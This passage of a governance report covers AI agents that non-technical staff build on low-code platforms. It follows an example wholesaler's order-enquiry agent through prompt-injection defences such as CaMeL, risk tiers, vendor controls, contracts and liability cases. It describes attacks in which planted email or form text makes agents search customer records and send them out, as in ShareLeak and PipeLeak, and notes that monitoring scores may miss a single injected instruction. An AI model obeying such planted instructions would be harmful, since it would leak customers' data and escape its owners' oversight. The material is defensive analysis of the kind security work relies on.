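The protections so far let the same model read a stranger's email and decide which tools to use. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, divides this work. In the order-enquiry agent, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A planning model reads the manager's instructions, but not the email, and writes a short program: identify the order, look it up, draft a reply, send it to the customer.
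2. Ordinary software runs the program one step at a time.
3. When a step depends on the email, a second model reads it and returns a value, such as an order number. This model has no tools.
4. The software records where each value came from and who may see it.
5. Before each tool runs, the software checks those records against fixed rules, for example that a customer may receive only information about their own orders.

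A planted instruction to search for every customer never reaches the planning model, so it can't add a step to the program. At worst, it makes the second model return a wrong value. If that value is another customer's order number, the rule stops the reply from revealing the order. The email could still influence the wording of the reply, so CaMeL doesn't guarantee that everything the agent writes is true.

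On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The gap may be larger for tasks where the right steps depend on the incoming text. If a customer emails to cancel one chair, change the fabric on another and deliver the order to a new office, a planning model that never sees the email can't plan for the three different tools the request requires.

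#### Following information through the agent

CaMeL's last two steps are an example of information-flow control, a much older idea from computer security. The software labels data and keeps the labels with it. A customer's order might have the label "Customer A only". A reply based on the order gets the same label, and the mail tool won't send that reply to anyone but Customer A.

Language models make this difficult because anything they read can affect any part of their output. If a model has seen records for customers A and B, nobody can be certain which parts of its answer came from which record. The safe course is to label the answer as containing both customers' data, which means neither customer may receive it. Agents that read many sources can quickly become unable to send anything useful.

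One protection against prompt injection is to process untrusted material separately. Salerno and colleagues describe a system by Kravchenko and colleagues that does this in a temporary branch of the conversation. The branch returns a result in a fixed format, which the software checks. The system deletes the rest of the branch, so the original text never reaches the main model.

#### What low-code builders can use

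Microsoft's 2025 list of security features for Copilot Studio contains no equivalent of CaMeL, and it is unclear whether any other low-code platform offers one. The list includes a related feature, then in preview, that carries sensitivity labels from Microsoft's business database over to an agent's actions and outputs. These labels could help protect confidential data after the agent uses it. But they indicate how secret the data is, not whether a stranger wrote it, so they do not prevent a planted instruction from determining the agent's next step.

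Some existing tools keep part of the work out of the model's control. Agentforce can pass a verified customer's ID to an order look-up without letting the model alter it. A builder can go further by running the whole job as a fixed workflow and giving the model one small task within it. At the wholesaler, the model would read the email and return only an order number and a question type from a short list. The workflow would then check that the order belonged to the sender, look it up and fill in a standard reply.

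A stranger could then do little more than make the model choose the wrong reply. The sales manager might be able to build this version without IT's help, since business users were making such workflows long before language models existed. But it would lose much of what made an agent attractive. The customer who writes that the blue chairs haven't arrived, without giving an order number, would again have to wait for a person.

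## How can an organisation govern agents built by its own staff?

Narrow permissions, fixed workflows and approval steps protect a company only if somebody makes sure builders use them. At the furniture wholesaler, the sales manager decided alone what the order-enquiry agent could read, who could start it and whether it needed approval to send email. Governance is the set of rules and tools a company uses to take part in such decisions, from who may build an agent to when to shut it down.

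### Before anyone builds

Microsoft's deployment guidance says that every connector in Copilot Studio is available to every builder by default. Administrators can limit who may build, and in which environment, by withholding licences, blocking free trials or opening an environment only to certain groups of staff.

The default environment is harder to close. *8 Power Platform DLP Policy Best Practices* explains that everyone with a standard licence for Power Apps or Power Automate, Microsoft's tools for applications and workflows, can build there, and that many have no training. Administrators cannot stop them from building, so the article advises blocking every connector that can be blocked there.

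Microsoft's *Implement a zoned governance strategy* recommends three zones. In the first, anyone may build agents, but the agents stay private and can only read content the builder can already open. In the second, trained builders approved by IT make agents for other teams, with help from a coach and a review by IT. In the third, professional developers build the agents the business depends on. The order-enquiry agent writes to customers, so it would not fit the first zone, and the sales manager would need IT's approval to build it.

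#### Data policies

A data policy is an administrator's rule about which connectors an agent may use, and which it may use together. In Copilot Studio, the administrator sorts connectors into Business, Non-business and Blocked groups. An agent may not combine Business connectors with Non-business ones. In Microsoft's example for apps and workflows, SharePoint and Salesforce are both in the Business group, so staff can move data between them but not to Non-business connectors. Facebook and Twitter are in the Blocked group, so nobody can use them.

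Builders who violate a policy see an error message and cannot publish the agent. Microsoft has enforced these policies for all customers since early 2025 and no longer lets companies exempt particular agents. A new policy can stop existing agents from working, so an administrator should check which ones it would affect before switching it on.

This kind of data policy would probably not stop the order-enquiry agent from leaking data. The CRM and the company's email are both business tools, so most administrators would put them in the same group. Separating them would prevent the leak, but it would also block every other agent in that environment that looks up customers in the CRM and emails them.

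Other settings in the same policy would help more. Administrators can block chat without a sign-in and limit direct web requests to listed addresses, such as the delivery firm's. They can also block event triggers everywhere except in an environment reserved for agents that have passed a review, though this also blocks automated tests that run under a signed-in account.

Microsoft has been working on a stricter replacement. According to a notice on itelio's website, Microsoft released a feature on 4 June 2026 that uses a single list of permitted connectors and actions and blocks everything else. An administrator could allow an agent to search the CRM but not to delete records. Microsoft then disabled the feature and said it would announce a new date. The new design drops the Business and Non-business groups, so a company would probably need separate environments to keep two permitted connectors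 apart.

### Review in proportion to risk

If every agent needs the same review, specialists will spend their time on harmless ones while risky ones wait. Microsoft says it checks its employees' personal agents automatically and has security and privacy specialists review agents that serve a whole department or the company. Security Magazine's *Governance in the Age of Citizen Developers and AI* (2025) suggests sorting projects by business, governance and technical complexity, but a sales manager may find complexity hard to judge.

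Three yes-or-no questions, close to the conditions in Meta's Rule of Two, would be easier to answer:

1. Can the agent reach confidential data or an important system?
2. Can anyone outside the company put text in front of it?
3. Can it send something outside the company, or change a record, without a person's approval?

An agent with no "yes" answers goes in tier 1 and needs only automatic checks. An agent with one or two goes in tier 2, where a trained colleague looks at it before the builder shares it. An agent with three goes in tier 3 and needs a security specialist.

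| Agent | Confidential data or important system | Outsiders' text | Sends or changes things unapproved | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook agent | No | No | No | 1 |
| Handbook agent with HR records | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Sales-briefing agent | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Sales-briefing agent with email | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Order-enquiry agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

The handbook agent answers employees' questions about holidays and expenses from the staff handbook. If its builder then connects it to the HR records so that it can tell people how much leave they have left, this connection alone moves it up to tier 2.

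The sales-briefing agent summarises a customer's history for a salesperson before a call. Its builder would probably answer "no" to the second question, because only colleagues use it. But if the website's contact form saves enquiries in the CRM, the agent can read a stranger's text, as Agentforce did in ForcedLeak. Someone who knows where the company's data comes from should check that answer. If the builder later adds an email connector to send customers follow-ups, the agent moves to tier 3 and has the same dangerous combination as the order-enquiry agent.

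A tier 2 reviewer can check whose login the agent uses, who can start it and whether it needs everything it can access. A tier 3 reviewer can follow David C's advice and ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Microsoft's reviews of its own wide-reaching agents also include a privacy assessment and threat modelling, in which specialists work out how someone might attack a system.

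The questions cover the kind of access an agent has but not the amount. An order-enquiry agent that could see only three values about one verified customer would still get three "yes" answers, although it could do far less harm than one that can see 480,000. The tier should therefore determine who reviews an agent, and the reviewer can approve it on condition that the builder narrows its permissions.

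#### When to review again

An agent approved only to read information can later be given a tool that sends it. In Copilot Studio, a new tool takes effect only when someone republishes the agent, so the company can review the agent again at that point. ChatGPT's compliance records include the full set-up of every Workspace Agent and every change to it, so an administrator could use software to detect newly added tools.

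The vendor of a connected app can also change what an agent is able to do. OpenAI advises administrators to decide whether new actions in an app become available automatically or wait for review. With automatic approval, an app that could only search might later gain the ability to send messages without anyone at the company having chosen that.

#### How long people wait

Reviews take time. *Zones and Tiers*, a governance guide for financial firms, lets staff approve their own personal agents, requires a manager's approval for team agents and sends company-wide ones to a committee. Its estimated set-up time is one or two days in the lowest tier and three to six weeks in the highest. A furniture wholesaler could set up its agents much faster. In Nudge Security's data, the median organisation with any agents had seven, few enough for one person to review in a week or so. A company with thousands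 of agents has to rely on automatic checks for most of them.

### Keeping track of agents in use

A company needs an inventory of its agents because it cannot review, repair or switch off an agent it does not know about. Zeltser, in *Security Governance at the Speed of Vibe Coding*, recommends recording what data each tool uses, where it runs, what permissions it has and who owns it. Zeltser is writing about apps employees make with AI coding tools, but the same list suits agents. Employees will not reliably register what they build, so Zeltser advises detecting these tools automatically through the platforms, the network and employees' computers.

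Each agent also needs an owner. Microsoft recommends naming a person to review the agent's permissions and confirm that the company still needs it. The sales manager can say whether the order-enquiry agent is still useful, but may not know whether its CRM access is too broad. For a tier 3 agent, the company could also name a technical contact.

Logs let the company find out afterwards what an agent did. For Workspace Agents, OpenAI's compliance logs cover runs, requests to connected apps and changes to triggers and memory. OpenAI aims to add 99% of events to the logs within 30 minutes. This is fast enough to catch an attacker who needs several days of attempts, but the order-enquiry agent could email a batch of customer records in seconds, before anyone saw the log entry.

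#### Spending limits

Agents cost money each time they run, and an agent that starts by itself can run up a bill overnight. For example, the order-enquiry agent might answer a customer's automatic reply, receive another automatic reply and answer that too. A stranger could also run up a bill by flooding the mailbox.

OpenAI lets administrators limit spending for a whole workspace or for everyone in a particular role. As of April 2026, it offered no cap or alert for a single agent. A runaway agent could therefore use up credits that colleagues in the same role need, and reaching the cap could stop their agents too. For an agent that answers email, an hourly limit on replies would be a more precise safeguard, if the platform or the mail system offers one.

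### Retiring an agent

Giving each agent an end date prevents a forgotten one from running for years. The sales manager could have set the copy made for the January clearance sale to expire on 31 January. A permanent agent could need renewal once a year, with its owner answering the three review questions again. The owner needs a warning before an agent expires, because if the order-enquiry agent stops without notice, customers' emails will go unanswered.

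A change of job should also prompt a review of the person's agents. Zeltser suggests flagging everything a person built when they move or leave, so that someone can take it over or retire it. This works best if HR's leaving checklist includes agents, since IT may not hear about a move from sales to purchasing until weeks later, if at all.

Deleting the agent does not finish the job. As AgentForger showed, an administrator also has to withdraw its OAuth grants. At the wholesaler, someone should:

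- switch off the mailbox trigger and arrange for a person to read the mail;
- check whether any other agent, such as the clearance-sale copy, uses the same connections;
- revoke the connections to the CRM, SharePoint and email;
- ask the delivery firm for a new API key if other tools still need one, because copies of the old one may remain in other agents;
- keep the logs, in case a leak comes to light later.

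*Zones and Tiers* sets log retention at 30 days for its lowest tier, one year for the middle and ten years for the highest. Ten years suits regulated financial firms. A wholesaler would have to weigh the value of old logs against the risk of storing customers' messages for years.

### What the vendors sell

Some controls come with the platform and others cost extra. The table combines Microsoft's and OpenAI's documentation with prices from Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) and AI Tool Briefing's *Microsoft Agent 365 GA* (2026).

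| Control | What it covers | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Power Platform data policies | Microsoft's low-code platform | Microsoft lists only an administrator role as a requirement |
| Managed environments | Microsoft's low-code platform | Premium licence for each active user, or a capacity add-on |
| Agent 365 | Microsoft's agents, and those on other platforms the company connects | $15 per user a month; basic registry included in Microsoft 365 Business plans |
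| Agent risk controls | Agents visible to Microsoft's security tools | Microsoft 365 E7 at $99 per user a month, or Agent 365 with Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 |
| ChatGPT administrator settings | ChatGPT Workspace Agents | Compliance logs need an Enterprise or Edu plan |

Microsoft's managed environments give administrators extra controls, including limits on sharing, weekly usage reports, a welcome message for new builders and a feature that sends new builders to their own environment instead of the default one. A limit on sharing would have stopped the sales manager from offering the agent to the whole company in one step. Microsoft includes these features in Copilot Studio licences, but employees who use ordinary apps or workflows in the same environment may need premium licences too.

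If ten people at the wholesaler manage or use agents, Agent 365 would cost $1,800 a year and E7 $11,880. E7 is a full office suite, so it would replace some of the software the company already pays for. Small companies can start with the basic registry.

#### Agent 365

Agent 365 lists a company's agents in one registry. Microsoft announced in November 2026 that agents from Salesforce, ServiceNow, OpenAI and others would also get Entra identities, with the rollout due to finish in December. Once an administrator connects a platform, the registry shows each agent's owner and tools and, for some platforms, what the agent has done. This would help the many companies in Nudge's data that have agents on more than one platform.

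An organisation can see its agents more easily than it can control them. According to Microsoft's documentation, Agent 365 does not control how other companies' agents behave while they run, though an administrator can block one that lacks the required controls. Power Platform's data policies do not apply to Salesforce's Agentforce, so the wholesaler would still have to set limits separately in Salesforce. ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, introduced in 2025, has a similar purpose to Agent 365 and also covers AI from other vendors.

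#### The October 2026 risk controls

On 19 October 2026, Abdo announced controls that reduce an agent's powers as it starts to look dangerous (*Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, 2026). According to Riley (*Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, 2026), Microsoft's security tools give each agent a risk score and update it continuously. The score rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or company intended. The agent might first lose the ability to change anything but keep its read access, then need a person's approval for important actions. At the highest scores, the system isolates or stops it.

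The order-enquiry agent would be a difficult case because its normal work is searching for customers and emailing people, so one planted instruction may produce nothing that looks like drift. The score would be more likely to rise after dozens of unusual searches. If the system then stopped the agent from sending email, it could limit a long attack, but the first stolen records might already have been sent.

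Another of the new controls gives an agent only the access it needs for one task and withdraws that access afterwards. The agent can never have more authority than the person it works for, but an agent working for the sales manager could still see all 40,000 customers, because the manager can. The control would make little difference unless the company defined the task narrowly, for instance as one verified customer's order.

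Digital Matters, citing GeekWire, reported in October that the controls were in private preview. Microsoft moved the risk score to a wider preview on 17 November. A company choosing protections in December 2026 can set narrow permissions now and should treat the risk scores as a possible addition to them.

### OWASP's checklists

OWASP, an online community led by a non-profit foundation, publishes free security guidance, including widely used lists of the ten main risks in a field. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises the list for agents. The first entry, agent goal hijack, covers prompt injection. Identity and privilege abuse covers borrowed authority, such as the sales manager's login. Human–agent trust exploitation includes tricking a person into approving something unsafe.

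The list is most useful to a reviewer for risks a builder would not think of, such as false information planted in an agent's memory, a tampered tool from another company, or one fault that spreads through several connected agents. It does not show which risks matter for a particular agent, so it works better as a set of questions for tiers 2 and 3 than as a form for every builder to fill in.

OWASP's older list of risks for low-code development, also known as citizen development, focuses more on problems that arise without an attack. Examples are apps that let others act through the builder's account and apps that nobody keeps track of. These risks match several of the problems Microsoft found in Copilot Studio agents. An inventory and a named owner address them directly.

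People with products to sell have helped with both lists. Members of Microsoft's AI security team reviewed the agent list, and Michael Bargury of Zenity has led the low-code work. The risks are still real, but a vendor's claim to cover them needs checking. Microsoft, for example, says that building agents from predefined actions limits unsafe use of tools. Predefined actions do stop an agent from acquiring new tools, but the tools it already has can still be unsafe. Tenable's travel agent exposed card details through an action its builders had chosen themselves.

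### Central approval or free building?

Security specialists disagree about how much a company should check before an employee can use a new agent. One argument for central approval is that some harm cannot be undone, such as an agent emailing a customer list to a stranger. A reviewer can also notice that an agent is poorly suited to its purpose, which an automatic rule about connectors cannot do.

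Zeltser argues for "guardrails, not gates", meaning automatic limits that are always on instead of a queue for permission. The argument draws on Etsy, an online marketplace whose developers released code dozens of times a day. The security team could not review each release in advance, but the rapid release process also let it repair flaws in minutes. Quick repair suits software flaws that nobody has exploited yet, but works less well for an agent that may leak data the first time a stranger tries to get it. Etsy's experience therefore supports light checks for the handbook agent more than for the order-enquiry agent.

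The other argument against approval is that employees will avoid it. A sales manager who faces six weeks of review might connect the CRM to a personal account on an outside service, which the company's data policies and logs do not cover. Zeltser cites a survey by Retool, which sells a platform for building internal software, in which 60% of respondents had built software outside IT's oversight in the past year. This does not show that slow approval was the reason. Some respondents may not have known that a rule existed, since many workers in Okta's survey found their employer's AI policies unclear or missing.

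Bargury (2024) argues in *Citizen Development Moves Too Fast for Its Own Good* that people making a risky decision sometimes need an interruption, because an automation will keep sharing files even when one of them is confidential. But Bargury warns that too much friction makes people work around the controls, and proposes a second look only where it matters, such as when an automation involves an outside company. Zeltser also wants employees to work with security or IT experts on anything that handles sensitive data.

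The two sides are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, and the practical question is how many agents a person needs to review. It seems reasonable to let staff build freely in tier 1, where a mistake does little damage, and to require approval in tier 3. The company can make staff less tempted to avoid the approval queue by promising an answer within a few days and offering a ready-made alternative. For example, an approved order look-up that already checks who the customer is would save the sales manager work and make the agent safer.

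### Does governance reduce incidents?

Microsoft's account of its own programme describes the reviews, the training and two agents that employees find useful, but does not report how many incidents occurred before or after the reviews began. Zeltser and Bargury argue from experience with earlier technology and do not compare companies with different rules. Their advice is plausible because it targets known weaknesses, such as abandoned agents and logins with too much access, but their evidence does not show how much harm a company would avoid by following it.

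A single company could not reliably judge its controls by counting incidents, because serious ones are rare and a year without any may be luck. The count could even rise after the company introduces an inventory and logs, because it would notice mistakes it used to miss. A large company could learn more by introducing reviews in some departments before others and running the same harmless test attacks on agents in both groups. It should also count the unapproved tools that staff in each group use, because a review process that drives builders to those tools could look successful in the company's own records.

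## How is responsibility divided between builder, employer and platform vendor?

Suppose a stranger's email makes the order-enquiry agent send out 40 customers' records. The sales manager built the agent, the wholesaler let it answer customers, and Microsoft supplied the platform. To divide responsibility sensibly, the wholesaler has to ask who could have prevented the leak, who knew it might happen and who had agreed to bear the cost, and these are often different parties.

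### The shared responsibility model

Cloud vendors split security duties with their customers under the "shared responsibility model". The vendor secures the service, and the customer secures its own data, accounts and settings. For example, the vendor is responsible if someone breaks into its servers, while the customer is responsible if it makes a folder of invoices public by mistake.

The division of responsibility depends on the type of service. In an e-book on AI security, Microsoft explains that a customer who builds a custom application on its AI platform must secure both the application and its use. With a ready-made service such as Copilot, Microsoft runs the application, but the customer still manages how staff use it and protects the data that goes in and comes out.

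Copilot Studio falls between these two types. The wholesaler buys it as a finished service, but the sales manager writes the agent's instructions, picks its tools and connects its data. An application developer would normally make those decisions.

SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, argues that shared responsibility works for cloud services because companies understand their part and have the skills to do it. Agents test whether companies still have that understanding and those skills. In SoftwareOne's description of Microsoft's approach to Agent 365, Microsoft provides the monitoring, policy and audit tools, and the customer "owns the outcomes". SoftwareOne finds this division reasonable but does not consider the question settled.

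The division is hardest to defend when the person who chose the customer's settings was told they needed no expertise. Aisha Hasan, a product manager for Copilot Studio at Microsoft, says the company is giving generative AI to "people with little to no technical background". Under the shared responsibility model, whatever those people choose counts as the customer's choice. The model therefore relies on the customer having expertise, even though Microsoft attracts builders by telling them they don't need any.

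Microsoft could reply that its customer is the wholesaler, not the sales manager. A company can hire someone who understands security, and its administrators can restrict who builds agents and which connectors they use. That argument is fair for a large company with a security team, but less convincing for a wholesaler with one IT administrator. Every builder can use every connector until somebody changes the setting, so the wholesaler becomes responsible for defaults it may never have looked at.

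### Flaw or configuration?

Capsule Security published its two form-based attacks, ShareLeak and PipeLeak, in April 2026. Microsoft had treated ShareLeak as a flaw in its product, while Salesforce had called the way PipeLeak got data out "configuration-specific", CSO Online reported.

Capsule found ShareLeak, a prompt injection vulnerability in Copilot Studio, on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026, according to *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026). The leak came before the patch, although the title suggests otherwise. Capsule called it "highly unusual" for Microsoft to assign a CVE number to a prompt injection in an agent-building platform.

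There are good reasons to call ShareLeak a product flaw. In Capsule's test, Copilot Studio added text from the form to the agent's instructions without checking it. The builder had no control over this step, while Microsoft could change it for every customer at once. The CVE also gave customers a reason to search their logs from the seven weeks between discovery and patch for signs of an attack.

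However, treating ShareLeak as an ordinary software flaw can mislead customers. stack.watch's *Jan 2026* (2026) lists it as command injection, in which software fails to neutralise outside text before using it in a command. Programmers can usually fix that kind of flaw completely, but David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixable. The builder's settings also affected the damage, since a limit on recipients would have kept the data inside the company.

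Salesforce's position has a similar basis. No vendor can guarantee that a model will ignore planted text, so an agent's safety depends partly on what the customer allows it to do. Salesforce cannot know which agents have a good reason to write to strangers, and it already offered a setting that required a person to approve an action. Salesforce's *The Importance of Human in the Loop for Agentforce*, a summary of a podcast with its employee Joshua Birk, attributes unpredictable agent behaviour mostly to a lack of guardrails.

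Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, has a commercial interest in objecting to human approval of "every single operation", because Capsule sells software that checks agents' actions automatically. The company announced $7 million in funding on the day it published. But Salesforce's own description of AI agents supports his objection. According to a Salesforce web page quoted by IT Brew (2025), they can "act autonomously without human oversight". A customer who read that would have little reason to think safety depended on a person approving each email.

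Salesforce also knew more about the risk than its customers did. It had learned from the ForcedLeak flaw in 2025 that a stranger's enquiry could redirect Agentforce. According to Capsule, Salesforce's fix for that flaw still allowed data to be sent out by email. In the PipeLeak test, the employee who asked about the planted lead saw no sign that data had left the company.

Claw Times reports that after Capsule's findings became public, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that email actions now needed human confirmation by default. Salesforce did not admit in this statement that its product had been faulty, but the new default protects customers who have never opened the settings, and only Salesforce could have given them that protection. The default also weakens Paz's objection, because a person has to confirm only emails, not every operation.

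Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, a security company's assessment, notes that the default does not cover custom actions, which can send email without confirmation unless someone turns it on for each action. Even so, a safe default makes blame easier to assign, because a builder who switches confirmation off has seen the safeguard and decided to do without it, unlike a builder who never knew it existed.

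### What the contracts provide

A contract can determine who pays for a leak, regardless of who could have prevented it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions agents take and the content agents share on their behalf. The clause covers a product called dots and "related agentic features", which appear to include Workspace Agents, though it does not name them.

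The same clause requires customers to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including reviewing what agents do and send. A wholesaler that lets an order-enquiry agent answer email overnight might not meet this requirement. After a leak, OpenAI could argue that the wholesaler had failed to provide the oversight it agreed to, even though OpenAI's own "Never ask" setting can allow unattended replies.

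Customers also use connected apps at their own risk, and OpenAI tells them to review an app's terms and privacy policy before enabling it. Few sales managers would do this before connecting a mailbox. Anyone who adds a custom connector, perhaps to reach the delivery firm, also comes under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (updated 17 December 2025). A business user can therefore take on a developer's obligations without realising they are doing development.

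An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages. OpenAI's indemnity for ChatGPT Enterprise customers applies to claims that the output infringes intellectual property, such as a copyright. A complaint from a customer whose address the agent leaked would be a different kind of claim. OpenAI offers no indemnity for beta or preview features, so a company should check an agent feature's status before relying on it.

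OpenAI's main agreement with businesses is the Services Agreement. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, the current version took effect on 1 January 2026 and has a liability cap tied to the customer's previous 12 months of spending. If the wholesaler had paid OpenAI $15,000 in that time and a leak cost it $200,000, it would bear $185,000 of the loss itself, even if OpenAI were at fault, unless an exception applied. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an undated version since replaced, had a similar cap, with exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities.

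Other platforms have their own contracts. Microsoft says its Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum govern data in its AI services. Its *Application Card* for Copilot Studio adds that customers must follow a code of conduct for enterprise AI. A company with agents on several platforms should compare the caps and indemnities in each contract, including Salesforce's, because OpenAI's terms may not be typical.

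The sales manager has probably never seen any of these documents. The wholesaler accepted them when it bought the service, so they divide responsibility between the wholesaler and the vendor. They do not determine which employee should answer to the wholesaler.

### Who should answer inside the company?

The sales manager who built the agent is an obvious candidate for responsibility, having chosen its tools and knowing what it is for. But the manager cannot narrow the CRM's permissions and may transfer to the purchasing department while the agent keeps running.

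The business owner of the process is the person in charge of the work the agent does. At the wholesaler this might be the head of sales, who benefits from faster replies and can decide whether an agent should write to customers without supervision. Someone will still hold that post after the builder leaves. The head of sales probably can't judge the technical risk, but can insist that someone else assess it before the agent is put into use.

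The IT administrator can block connectors and restrict accounts, but may not know the agent exists. If the sales team gets the credit for every useful agent and the administrator gets the blame for every leak, the administrator also has good reason to refuse all requests.

Executives cannot inspect every agent, but they decide whether untrained staff may build agents and whether anyone has time to review them. If an executive opened the platform to everyone and appointed no reviewer, a data leak would result partly from that decision.

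The business owner therefore seems the best person to hold responsible for a particular agent, and the executive for the company's overall arrangements. The administrator can be held responsible for applying the limits the company has agreed, and the builder for accurately describing what the agent does.

### Singapore's model framework

The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) gives guidance on dividing these duties. It starts from the principle that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Singapore's digital ministry launched the first version in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) last updated the framework on 5 June.

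IMDA illustrates how a company might divide the work among four groups. The last column applies its scheme to the wholesaler.

| Group | Main duties | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Key decision makers | Set goals, permitted uses and limits on data access; decide how staff escalate problems | Managing director |
| Product teams | Design, test and monitor agents; teach users | Sales manager |
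| Cybersecurity teams | Set basic protections; supply secure templates; run test attacks | IT administrator or an outside firm |
| Users | Use agents responsibly; attend training; report problems | Sales team |

The sales manager ends up with the product team's duties, although IMDA's examples of that group's members include AI and software engineers. None of the four groups is meant for a builder without technical training. IMDA does warn of a related problem, that people who use agents to write software may lack the expertise to review the code.

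The framework also describes how the accounting and consulting firm PwC divides duties for agents that draft parts of its internal reports in Singapore. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, a specialist team builds and maintains the agents, and employees check the drafts before using them. Much of this would suit the wholesaler, but PwC's use case owner can rely on specialists to build the agents.

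IMDA advises companies to clarify in their vendor contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. If a contract leaves gaps, the company should reconsider whether the agent is worth the risk, or give it less access to sensitive data. A furniture wholesaler is unlikely to persuade OpenAI or Microsoft to rewrite a standard contract, so reducing the agent's access is the more realistic option. IMDA also includes sending communications among the irreversible actions for which a company might require approval, in line with Salesforce's new default.

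### Can the builder fairly be blamed?

The sales manager's share of the blame depends on what the manager had been shown. If the manager read Copilot Studio's warning about the author's credentials and still shared the agent widely, it would be fair to hold the manager partly responsible when a temporary worker looked up customers' records. But the manager would not have learned from that warning that a customer's email could contain instructions the agent might follow.

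Some risks are clear without technical knowledge. The sales manager knew that the SharePoint folder contained frank notes on slow payers and that strangers write to the mailbox. Anyone in that job could have asked whether an agent that answers strangers should be able to read those notes. But a sales manager would have no reason to suspect a mistake in the platform's own address filter.

The employer can change what it is fair to expect of a builder. If the wholesaler has explained prompt injection and told staff to get approval before connecting an agent to outside email, a manager who ignores the rule deserves more of the blame. The wholesaler deserves much of the blame if it put the rule somewhere the manager would never look.

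Blaming builders too readily could also make leaks harder to contain. The sales manager may be the first to notice an odd reply in the sent mail, and IT needs to know early enough to stop the agent and save the logs. A manager who expects to be punished for a risk nobody explained might quietly delete the agent instead of reporting the problem.

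## Who is liable in law when an agent causes harm?

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because the law does not treat software as a person that can owe duties or pay damages. If the order-enquiry agent makes a false promise or leaks an address, the injured customer has to claim against a person or a company, usually the wholesaler, which deployed the agent and is more likely than the sales manager to have money and insurance.

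Liability rules vary by country and by kind of harm, and a wholesaler that sells abroad may face several sets of rules at once. No reported court decision appears to concern an agent built by untrained staff, or harm caused by an injected instruction, so judges will have to apply rules made for employees, websites and older software.

### Wrong answers

The best-known decision on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the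 reduction within a week, but the airline refused to pay.

The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. A customer claiming this has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave wrong information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, just as its pages are. The link did not help Air Canada, because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.

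Moffatt won C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the price with bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision has little formal authority. Business Law Today points out that it does not come from a court, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" with only a superficial analysis of the problem. Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada neither explained how its chatbot worked nor produced the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal therefore did not decide whether a well-drafted clause would have protected the airline. But the reasoning does not depend on the technology, so another tribunal could easily apply it to a language model.

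Suppose the order-enquiry agent emails a customer that the wholesaler takes back unused chairs within 60 days, when the terms allow 14. A customer who orders 50 chairs because of that answer has a claim much like Moffatt's. A professional buyer who signed the written terms last month would find it harder to show that relying on the email was reasonable. A customer who planted an instruction that made the agent promise a refund would have almost no claim, because they could not reasonably rely on a promise they wrote themselves.

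### Contracts nobody meant to make

An agent that can accept orders might also commit the wholesaler to a bad deal. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for American states, covers contracts made by software. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as any program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step, which includes simple ordering software as well as AI agents.

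The West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction* sets out Section 14, which allows two such programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. A program and a person can also form one. So if the order-enquiry agent accepts an order for 50 chairs at $60 each when the list price is $150, the wholesaler can't escape the $4,500 loss merely by showing that no employee saw the email.

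The wholesaler may have other grounds for refusing to honour the price, because section 14 does not determine a contract's terms. Ohio's version, which Trellis' *Automated transaction* reproduces, leaves them to ordinary law. The wholesaler could argue that the customer had no reason to think an enquiry service could set prices. It could also argue mistake, since American courts can release one side from a contract if the other knew, or had reason to know, that the terms were an error. That argument is stronger for a price 60% below the list price than for one 5% below, which looks like an ordinary discount.

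The Act's own rule on errors protects people who make a slip while dealing with a company's program, such as typing 500 instead of 50, but not a company whose own program makes a mistake. The official comments describe the program as a tool of whoever uses it. They also say that AI might one day act autonomously, and leave it to the courts to interpret the Act accordingly.

The law is less clear when both sides use agents. Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a related case, *Quoine v B2C2*, in 2020. A fault on a currency exchange had led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange had reversed the trades. The majority judged whether the winning side knew of the mistake by what its programmer had known, and upheld the contracts. But those programs followed fixed rules. If a customer's purchasing agent accepted the wholesaler's mistaken price, neither company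 would have a programmer who had planned that response, and a court would have to decide whose knowledge counted.

### Leaked personal data

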